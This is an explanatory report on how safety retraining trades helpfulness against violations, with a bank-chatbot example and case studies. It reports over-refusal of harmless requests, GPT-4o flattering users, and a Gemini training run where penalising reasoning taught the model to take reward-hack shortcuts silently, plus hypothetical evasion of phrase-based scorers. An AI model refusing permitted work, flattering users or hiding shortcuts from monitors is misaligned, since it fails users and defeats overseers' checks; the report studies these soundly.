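Over-refusal comes from a boundary that training draws too wide. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, traced this to the sameness of refusals. Helpful answers all differ, but refusals resemble one another, so the gradients from harmful examples point in similar directions and add up. For a harmless question that looks harmful, let $m$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. A step on harmful examples with average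 gradient $\bar g$ changes it by

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}}) \cdot \bar g$$

where $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ are the gradients for teaching the model to refuse that harmless question and to answer it. In a Llama 2 chat model, the harmful-example gradients were closer to $g_{\text{refuse}}$. Learning to refuse dangerous requests therefore tends to push the model towards refusing harmless look-alikes too, even if every label in the training data is correct.

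Retraining changes a model's manner by moving it away from the reference model. The objective scores only some properties of an answer, and the rest can drift or follow whatever the raters happened to like. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with one clear answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts. Similarly, if a bank's raters reward caution about investments, its chatbot could also start hedging when customers ask about opening hours.

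### Comparing whole curves

Each choice of weight produces a candidate model with its own performance and violation rate. The candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures form a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. One method beats another along the whole curve if it performs better at every violation rate both methods can reach.

Chen and colleagues traced a short stretch of such a curve. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 ordinary requests and 100 harmless look-alikes, and then lowered the weight on the harmful examples. The middle column below averages their results on five tests of harmless look-alikes, and the last covers 516 harmful requests:

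| Training | Look-alikes answered | Safe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples at weight 1 | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| Harmful examples at weight 0.75 | 86.9% | 93.6% |
| Harmful examples at weight 0.5 | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| Weight 1, with projection | 87.4% | 98.1% |

Halving the weight on harmful examples raised the share of look-alikes answered by two percentage points, but it also raised the share of unsafe answers from 2.1% to 12.2%. The projection in the last row keeps the harmful examples at full weight but removes the part of the look-alikes' gradients that lies along the main directions of the harmful gradients. It nearly matched the half-weight model on look-alikes and was far safer, so it comes close to beating the whole curve. On a smaller test of 100 harmful requests, it scored one point below the full-weight model.

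One performance score and one violation rate per method aren't enough to show which method is better. Suppose one method gives the bank a chatbot with a performance score of 88 and a violation rate of 1%, and another gives 85 and 0.5%. Training the first chatbot until it also reaches 0.5% might reduce its score to 83, or only to 87. The developer needs to compare several candidates from each method, or at least compare the methods at equal safety, as Hounie and colleagues did to obtain their helpfulness figures.

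### From alignment tax to safety tax

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) used the term "alignment tax" for a side effect of turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT: training on customers' tasks made the model worse at some academic ones. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a difference in scores on a set of general tests:

$$\text{tax} = \text{score before} - \text{score after}$$

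Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI's added loss term for ordinary pre-training text greatly reduced the drops in performance without lowering raters' preference for the model, and that it worked better than a larger KL penalty. The new model beat GPT-3 on one test of common sense but still lagged behind it on two tests of reading comprehension and on translation.

A much larger loss appeared in models trained to reason at length before answering. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, s1.1-32B, and fine-tuned all its parameters for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. One dataset, DirectRefusal, paired harmful questions with a fixed, brief piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning. They measured accuracy on two mathematics tests and one science test, and harm on 1,000 requests:

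| Stage | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on brief refusals made the model safe but lowered its accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. Huang and colleagues concluded that a trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their data may have made the trade-off look worse than it has to be, though, because every DirectRefusal example showed the model a short piece of reasoning, and they included no mathematics to show that it should still reason at length on other tasks.

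Huang and colleagues' results for other models also show that quoting one score can mislead. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek reasoning model's science test score by only 1.0 point, which they tentatively attribute to the dataset's origin in a related DeepSeek model. But the share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. DirectRefusal reduced that share to 6.3% but lowered the science score by 15.2 points. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8.1 points with SafeChain and became no safer.

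The loss can also be small. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three older chat models on their 500 mixed examples, none lost more than 1.9 points on any of four general tests. The loss was probably smaller than in the Safety Tax experiment mainly because two-fifths of the examples were ordinary requests with helpful answers, and because the training changed only small additions to a block of middle layers. The tests were multiple-choice, so they may not reveal damage to long reasoning.

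*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that adding synthetic alignment data to existing training mixes had a marginal effect on general abilities. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the tax as partly recoverable and sometimes negative, meaning the model improves. Even when the average is unchanged, the new model can fail on requests that the old one handled correctly, which are called negative flips.

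### Counting needless refusals

General tests of ability rarely reveal over-refusal, because their questions don't sound dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures it with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Without the unsafe questions, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

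The largest Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Removing the system prompt reduced these figures to 14% and 15.6%. The 2023 version of GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues attributed these refusals to "lexical overfitting", excessive sensitivity to particular words. For example, Llama 2 usually identified a question as being about a video game but still refused to answer it.

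Chen and colleagues found something similar inside the smaller Llama 2 model. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal signals to tell harmful requests from harmless look-alikes. At layer 13, it ranked a random harmful request above a random look-alike about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By layer 29 this had dropped to 68%, so the model evidently computes the distinction and then partly loses it.

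Newer models score close to the maximum on XSTest. Qwen3-8B answered 96.0% of its harmless questions before any retraining, but only 84.4% of those in the hard portion of a successor, OR-Bench. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models, none of them at the current frontier. Llama-3-8B refused 2.8% of harmless requests in one collection, 4.2% in XSTest and 11.1% in OR-Bench, so an over-refusal rate depends on the choice of requests as much as a violation rate does. Refusals can also be concentrated on certain subjects within a collection. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless requests in a collection about social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people.

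Across the 21 models, the audit found almost no correlation between needless refusals and harmful answers ($r = -0.03$). These are some of the OR-Bench results:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Tightening a limit can still reduce a model's general performance. Models differ in data, design and training, so each has its own trade-off curve, and some curves are better than others. Changing a weight usually moves a model along its own curve, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports the same tension between two ways of training reasoning models. R2D produced many more refusals of harmful requests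 but often many more of harmless ones too, while SafeChain reduced needless refusals but gave limited protection.

Retraining can even reduce over-refusal if the starting model over-refuses often enough. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answered 26.5% of the look-alikes in the hard portion of OR-Bench. After Chen and colleagues' plain fine-tuning, which included look-alikes with helpful answers, it answered 66.0%. Its share of safe answers to the 516 harmful requests fell by only about two percentage points.

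### Remedies and their price

Mixing in general data directly counters the conflict between gradients, because the old tasks then contribute to every training step. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a toy model with one old and one new behaviour. Supervised training on new data alone eventually removes the old behaviour completely, while a mix containing 20% old data keeps it at a share of exactly 20%. Mixing takes extra computing time and requires suitable data. The bank would also have to remove forbidden advice from the old conversations before reusing them.

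A KL penalty needs no correct answers, only requests on which to compare the new model with the reference model. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a penalty measured on the new task can prevent forgetting only if the new requests are close enough to the old ones. Measuring it on old requests gives a stronger guarantee but requires the developer to keep them, which may raise privacy problems. A sensible compromise for the bank would be a strong penalty on ordinary banking questions and a weak one on investment questions, where the bank wants the chatbot to change.

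Averaging is simpler still. The developer takes each parameter from the old model and the retrained one and computes a point between them:

$$\theta_{\alpha} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion parameters got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension as its reward rose during training. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off between reward and these abilities than nearly every alternative, including early stopping, penalizing parameter changes and training only a few parameters. Averaging also beat mixing in pre-training data on two of three tests, even when there was four times as much pre-training data as new data, perhaps because that was still only about 0.01% of the pre-training text.

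All these remedies reduced the reward as well as the loss in general performance, so averaging undoes some of what the retraining achieved. But the bank needs only one training run to try different averages. It could build ten averaged chatbots, count the violations in each, and choose the one closest to the old model that still meets the 0.5% limit.

Training few parameters limits how much can go wrong. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's existing parameters and trains a small addition to each chosen table of them:

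$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

Here $W$ is the original table, $a$ is a scaling constant, and $r$, the rank, sets the size of the tables $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, ordinary training adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 1 adjusts 8,192.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, applied LoRA to three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the same DirectRefusal data that had badly damaged reasoning in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Training all the parameters reduced reasoning ability, as it had in that experiment. LoRA made the models about as safe while keeping their reasoning close to its original level, with slight drops in a few cases, and rank 1 was enough. Since both methods used the same safety data, this suggests that much of the Safety Tax came from unnecessary changes to the parameters.

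LoRA limits how complicated a change training can make to the model, and its success may not carry over to the bank's chatbot. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that it stopped working well on a model trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. They theorize that surplus rank does more harm when the ability to be preserved is simpler. However, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) recommends LoRA for such instruction-following models and reports that it preserves their performance. Because these findings conflict, the bank would have to test LoRA on its own chatbot.

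### Learning from the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning often preserves old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods by training dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. As the models learned the new task, their scores on unrelated tests barely changed under reinforcement learning but fell under supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. The reinforcement learning used no KL penalty.

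Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning starting from answers the model already gives. Suppose the bank samples answers from its chatbot, discards the 4% that contain personal advice, and trains the chatbot to match the rest. Each compliant answer then becomes slightly more likely, and the KL divergence from the old chatbot is $-\log 0.96$, or about 0.04. If the bank instead trains the chatbot to always give a stock refusal that it now gives 2% of the time, the divergence is $-\log 0.02$, or about 3.9. Both chatbots would comply perfectly, but the second would differ much more from the old one. Shenfeld and colleagues also proved, for a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward finds the model closest to the starting one among those that always pass.

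They then tested whether this distance predicts forgetting. They trained a small network to label handwritten digits as odd or even, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even one, and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. The 96% and 71% figures use divergence averaged over the original model's answers. When averaged over the new model's answers, as in the bank example, it explained 93% in the small network.

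Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when Shenfeld and colleagues used the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs. In another test, reinforcement learning that used only successful answers did about as well as the usual kind, which also penalises failures. So the bank might get much of the benefit by fine-tuning on new, compliant answers from its own chatbot. But such training, like upweighting logged answers, can only strengthen answers the chatbot already gives.

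Later work complicates the explanation. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained by reinforcement learning retained more of its earlier ability despite a larger KL divergence. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that one supervised model beat the reinforcement-learning models on a difficult science test, and argues that forgetting depends on how well the training answers suit the model. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) finds that models can also forget during reinforcement learning, failing on problems they could solve earlier, and that replaying successful answers reduces this. Training on answers close to the model's own still looks like a good default, but a low divergence doesn't replace testing the model's abilities.

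### A cap on refusals for the bank

None of these remedies sets a ceiling on over-refusal. The bank's second limit does, and it can have its own multiplier:

$$R(\theta) - \lambda_v\,(v - 0.5) - \lambda_o\,(o - 2)$$

Both rates, $v$ for violations and $o$ for refusals, are in percent here. With a step size of 1 and invented rates, training might go as follows:

| Round | Violations | Refusals | $\lambda_v$ after | $\lambda_o$ after |
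|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The pressure against giving advice first makes the chatbot refuse too much, so the second multiplier, which applies to needless refusals, rises until both limits hold. If both multipliers kept growing, the bank would have to add better examples or relax one of the limits. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses a multiplier on needless refusals in this way, with a limit that allows no increase, and reports that the limit held closely. But its method adjusts signals added to a model as the model runs, rather than retraining it.

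The 2% cap applies to refusals across all ordinary questions, so it can allow many refusals on one topic. If harmless investment questions, such as what an index fund is, make up 5% of ordinary questions, the chatbot could refuse 40% of them, answer everything else, and still meet the cap. The bank should therefore set a separate cap for harmless investment questions, with its own multiplier and enough test questions to measure it.

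The evaluation should also count useless answers. In Chen and colleagues' human evaluation, their best model refused only 10% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, but just 76% of its answers were both compliant and useful. A chatbot trained with a cap on refusals could learn to reply at length without answering, and those replies would pass as successes if only refusals were counted.

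## What happened when developers changed the weights for models in use?

Developers seldom publish what a change in reward signals did to a model that people were already using. OpenAI has described three cases in some detail. In two, a reward signal gave a model an unwanted habit, and in the third, OpenAI retrained a model to correct a fault. Google has described a penalty that went wrong in a training run that was not part of any product. OpenAI did not publish the reward weights in its cases, so outsiders can tell the direction in which a model's behavior changed but not how large a change in weight caused it.

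### Flattery in GPT-4o

The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are informative because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

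A signal can lose influence in this way even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 7 and 8. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the ratings have a weight of $w$, the flattering answer wins when

$$7 + 8w > 8 + 5w$$

or once $w$ passes 1/3. Similar arithmetic explains how changes can look harmless separately and still do damage together. Without the ratings, the candid answer leads by one point. A change that favours the flattering answer by 0.6 points leaves the candid one ahead, but two such changes put it behind.

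The updated model flattered users, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify flattery as the problem, and several were more concerned about tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' vague unease and decided to release the model.

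The trial with users was a weaker check than it appeared, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had supplied the new reward signal. A model that had learned to please raters would probably score well whether or not its answers were good for them.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, so some users had the faulty model for about five days.

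In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This reweighting is harder than it sounds because users give a thumbs-up within seconds, while their long-term satisfaction may take weeks to measure. OpenAI also added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, such as those involving deception or personality, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

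OpenAI did not disclose the weights before or after the update, how often either version flattered users, or how many people took part in the trial. It also did not report training the same model without the rating signal to see whether the flattery went away. The explanation is plausible, but the ratings may have mattered less than the other changes.

The bank could easily repeat this mistake. Many customers would probably rate "move your savings into this fund" above a polite explanation of why the chatbot can't advise them. Rewarding the chatbot for high ratings would then make the 0.5% limit harder to meet, and a trial scored by the same ratings would count violations as improvements.

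### Goblins in GPT-5.1 and its successors

ChatGPT used to offer a choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy, which was playful and enthusiastic about science. OpenAI trained its models for this personality with a reward signal that encouraged the style but also, unintentionally, gave especially high scores to metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. OpenAI saw a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. By then, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

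No test or training measurement had revealed the habit. Users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked them to include the word in the check. The results did not look alarming at the time. OpenAI found the link to Nerdy only months later, when it investigated again because the habit had increased with GPT-5.4.

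In that investigation, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared how each reward signal had scored answers with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy signal tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. Comparing answers to the same task matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, call for goblins anyway.

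This explained the goblin mentions under the Nerdy personality but not those elsewhere. The reward signal applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions without the prompt rose during training by nearly the same proportion. If the rate under Nerdy had gone from 2% to 6%, for example, the rate elsewhere might have gone from 0.02% to 0.06%. Training could produce this pattern by raising the word's underlying score by the same amount in both settings, since adding $\log 3$ to the score of a rare word roughly triples its probability, whatever that probability was.

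OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that could strengthen the habit from one round of training to the next:

1. The reward signal favours a playful style, and some of the highly rewarded answers contain creature words.
2. The model uses those words more often in the answers it writes during training.
3. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The model trained on these examples becomes more inclined to use the words.

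Suppose a round of reinforcement learning triples the rate of a tic that starts at 0.1% of answers. If every new model starts from clean examples, each one ends at 0.3%. If each model instead learns from its predecessor's answers and reproduces their rate, the tic reaches 0.3%, then 0.9%, then 2.7%. Removing the reward at that point stops the growth, but the next model still starts at 2.7% because its training data contains the tic at that rate.

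OpenAI therefore removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. It had already retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, which reduced goblin mentions by GPT-5.4's reasoning version without any retraining. Filtering by word takes some care. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as further tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

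GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so OpenAI added its stopgap instruction to the Codex prompt.

OpenAI published relative increases and shares but no absolute rate in its text, so a reader can't tell whether goblins appeared in one answer in a million or one in a thousand before the 175% rise. It did not say how many datasets it audited or how much weight the Nerdy signal had. The diagnosis is much better supported than the one for GPT-4o, but OpenAI's account, published in April 2026, includes no results from a model trained after both corrections to show whether they worked.

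Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments suggest that fine-tuning a model on its own compliant answers helps preserve its abilities. But this training also preserves any habit that nobody has filtered out. If the bank removed every answer that its filter recognised as personal advice and trained the model on the rest, the training could still pass on hints and loaded comparisons that the filter missed.

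### An intended correction for conversations about distress

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. Its staff wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired answers, then trained the model to follow them. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal answers, analysed the model's answers or rated their safety. OpenAI says only that it "post-trained" the model, so the update may have involved new examples, new reward signals, different weights or all three.

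OpenAI measured the results in three ways. It estimated the drop in undesired answers in live traffic, asked clinicians to compare the new model with the older GPT-4o, and ran an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject:

| Subject | Drop in live traffic | Drop from GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Undesired answers in automated test, August version | October version |
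|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 73% | 8% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 23% | 9% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 42% | 50% | 3% |

The new model did better in all nine comparisons, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is much less certain. OpenAI built the automated tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, which puts the old model at a disadvantage. For example, two models might each fail on 10% of conversations, independently of one another. On a test made up entirely of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second 90%, although neither is better overall.

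The scores are consistent with an effect of this kind. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists results for 13 kinds of forbidden content. The two largest gains were on the tests for emotional reliance and mental health, which OpenAI created for this update. On its older tests for self-harm, the share of acceptable answers rose from 87.4% to 93.3% when users expressed an intention to harm themselves and from 80.5% to 89.0% when they asked for instructions. But OpenAI had also aimed the training at the subjects of the new tests, so even a neutral test would be expected to show larger gains there.

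The clinicians' ratings don't depend on the automated grader, but the clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, not with the August version of GPT-5, so their ratings can't separate the effect of this update from that of replacing GPT-4o. They reviewed more than 1,800 answers and agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. A score of 92% on the automated test measures how well the model followed OpenAI's written guides. Because experts disagree this often, a good clinician might still object to some of the answers that passed.

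Some clinicians may also have both written ideal answers and rated the model, since OpenAI lists both tasks for the same group. They could then favour a style they had helped to teach.

The live-traffic figures come closest to what users experienced, but they measure very rare events. Suppose a detector caught all of the 0.01% of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others. It would flag about ten ordinary messages for every correct one, so a drop in bad answers among the flagged messages would be weak evidence that the people in danger were getting better answers. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases.

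Retraining was also only one of the changes users saw. OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and sent some sensitive conversations to different models. The programmer Willison (2025) reproduced a statement from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, showing that OpenAI was testing this rerouting by September 28, days before the new model arrived. OpenAI attributes the drops for mental health and emotional reliance to the model update, but it attributes the drop for self-harm to both the improved model and "additional safeguards". The share of these drops due to retraining is unknown.

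The update appears to have done little harm in other areas. On 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. Of the 13 kinds of forbidden content, the model's answers got worse only on extremism, where the share of acceptable answers fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. The model resisted attempts to trick it slightly better in all four categories OpenAI tested. These comparisons cover everything that changed between August and October, so the retraining for distress may not have caused the losses.

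OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for its future models. It published the percentage by which the rate of undesired answers in live traffic fell, but not the rate itself, so a 65% drop could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. Neither document gives a figure for over-refusal, which on this subject could mean responding to every mention of sadness with a hotline number.

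### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

The case from Google shows a penalty teaching a model to hide a fault, though it resulted from a training error rather than a planned update and did not involve a model in use. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of earning a high score without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

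According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

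If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The number taken silently would have risen roughly fourfold, from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% figure is based on words rather than shortcuts, so it probably overstates the decline in mentioned shortcuts.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why training can have this effect. Suppose a shortcut earns an extra 0.5 points, and the penalty for a detected one is 1 point. The grader catches 90% of the shortcuts that the model mentions in its reasoning and 30% of those it doesn't:

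| Behaviour | Extra reward | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |

The silent shortcut earns the most reward, so training favours it. In this example, doubling the penalty would reduce the shortcut's net reward to 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. But if the grader caught only 5% of silent shortcuts, the penalty would have to exceed 10 points, and every false alarm would then do considerable damage.

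Google found the pattern when it re-examined an existing small run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's reasoning. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although two runs can also differ by chance. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

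The quoted passage does not give the size of the model, the weight of the penalty or the number of shortcuts the percentages are based on. The behaviour might be weaker or stronger in a full-sized model.

The bank would run a similar risk if its scorer relied on telltale phrases. Penalising "I recommend" could teach the chatbot to write "many people in your position choose this fund", which gives the same advice and is harder to detect.

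### Why the cases say little about limits

In the three cases that went wrong, a signal scored a proxy for what the developer wanted. Users' approval was the proxy for good answers, creature metaphors for a playful style, and silence about shortcuts for honest work. A smaller weight would have weakened each effect, but also whatever the signal did well. OpenAI dropped the goblin signal, and Google's comparison suggests that hiding the reasoning from the grader was enough to prevent the decline in openness.

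OpenAI had no test for flattery or for creature words before people noticed them. For conversations about distress, it defined and measured the fault before training against it. This is the only one of OpenAI's three cases with violation figures from before and after the training, and even then OpenAI announced no target. In none of the four accounts did a developer state a limit such as 0.5%, retrain a model in use, and then report whether the model met the limit.

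The cases also can't show how often reweighting goes wrong. Companies choose which episodes to publish, and a chatbot that flatters users or keeps mentioning goblins is hard to hide, whereas a slight rise in bad investment advice might never become public. Companies also don't usually publish articles about routine updates that worked as planned. Three of the four accounts come from one company, and no outside group has repeated the measurements. The bank can therefore use the cases as a list of faults to test for, but not to estimate its own chances of success.

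## How is a retrained model tested against the limit?

After retraining its chatbot, the bank has a candidate model but no proof that it works. The bank defines exactly what counts as personal advice, samples investment questions not used in training, and judges the candidate's answers. It then calculates the highest plausible violation rate given the results, and releases the candidate only if that rate is within the 0.5% limit.

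### Collecting and judging the answers

The bank should write the definition of a violation before anyone sees the candidate's answers. "Move your savings into this fund" is clearly a violation and an explanation of index funds clearly isn't, but reviewers could disagree about "many people in your position choose this fund". Two reviewers can test the definition by labelling the same few hundred answers. If they disagree on 1% of the answers, the disagreement is twice the size of the limit, and the definition needs more work.

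The held-out test set should be a random sample of recent investment questions. If these make up 5% of traffic, the bank has to sort through about 25,000 logged messages to find 1,260 of them. It also has to keep near-copies of the test questions out of the training data. Customers often ask the same thing twice, so splitting the data by customer is safer than splitting it by question.

The candidate answers each question with the system prompt and sampling settings it will have when deployed. If the test always picked the most probable token instead, it could miss a chatbot that gives advice one time in ten. Extra answers to the same question can't replace extra questions. Suppose the chatbot always gives advice on one question in 200 and never on the others. A test with ten answers to each of 60 questions would find no violations 74% of the time, compared with 5% for a test with one answer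 to each of 600 questions.

The judge may be a person or another language model, and either can make mistakes. If the judge catches a share $s$ of violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of acceptable answers, a true rate $v$ appears as

$$v_{\text{measured}} = s\,v + f\,(1 - v)$$

If a judge misses a fifth of violations and raises no false alarms, a true violation rate of 0.5% will measure as 0.4%, so the bank would have to test against 0.4%.

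False alarms are fairly easy to correct. At the 4.7% false-alarm rate of the better cost model in Pandit and colleagues' comparison, a judge would flag about 60 of 1,260 acceptable answers, and a person could reread them all. Missed violations are harder to find because they are mixed in with answers that nobody rereads. If 0.5% of answers violate the limit and the judge misses a fifth of those, 1,000 unflagged answers would contain about one violation.

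The bank can instead test the judge on known violations, such as those in the old chatbot's logs. If the judge catches 80 out of 100, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 72%. A true violation rate of 0.5% would then be measured as 0.36%. The retrained chatbot's remaining violations may also be subtler than the old ones, so the judge might catch a smaller share of them.

### How many answers are enough

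If the true violation rate were exactly 0.5%, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ independent answers would be $0.995^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 598$. With a perfect judge, 598 answers without a violation therefore show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.5%. With the judge that misses a fifth of violations, the bank would need 748.

If the judge finds $k$ violations in $n$ answers, the upper bound is the rate $v$ at which $k$ or fewer would turn up only 5% of the time:

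$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, v^{\,j} (1 - v)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

Larger tests can allow some violations and still support the same conclusion. The last three columns of this table give the chance that a candidate passes, depending on its true violation rate:

| Questions | Violations allowed | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.25% | True rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 598 | 0 | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| about 1,260 | 2 | 87% | 39% | 5% |
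| about 2,100 | 5 | 98% | 57% | 5% |
| about 3,390 | 10 | over 99% | 77% | 5% |

All four tests protect customers equally well, but the smallest rejects many good chatbots. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, would fail it 45% of the time. A developer can make such rejections less common by testing on more questions or by training the chatbot to a rate well below the limit.

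To pass, a candidate needs an upper bound below the 0.5% limit, not just a measured rate below it. Six violations in 1,260 answers is a measured rate of 0.48%, but the true rate could be as low as about 0.2% or as high as the upper bound of 0.94%, so the result is inconclusive. The bank could collect more answers if it had planned for this beforehand. If it instead kept adding questions until the bound fell below 0.5%, a candidate whose true rate is over the limit would have many chances to pass by luck.

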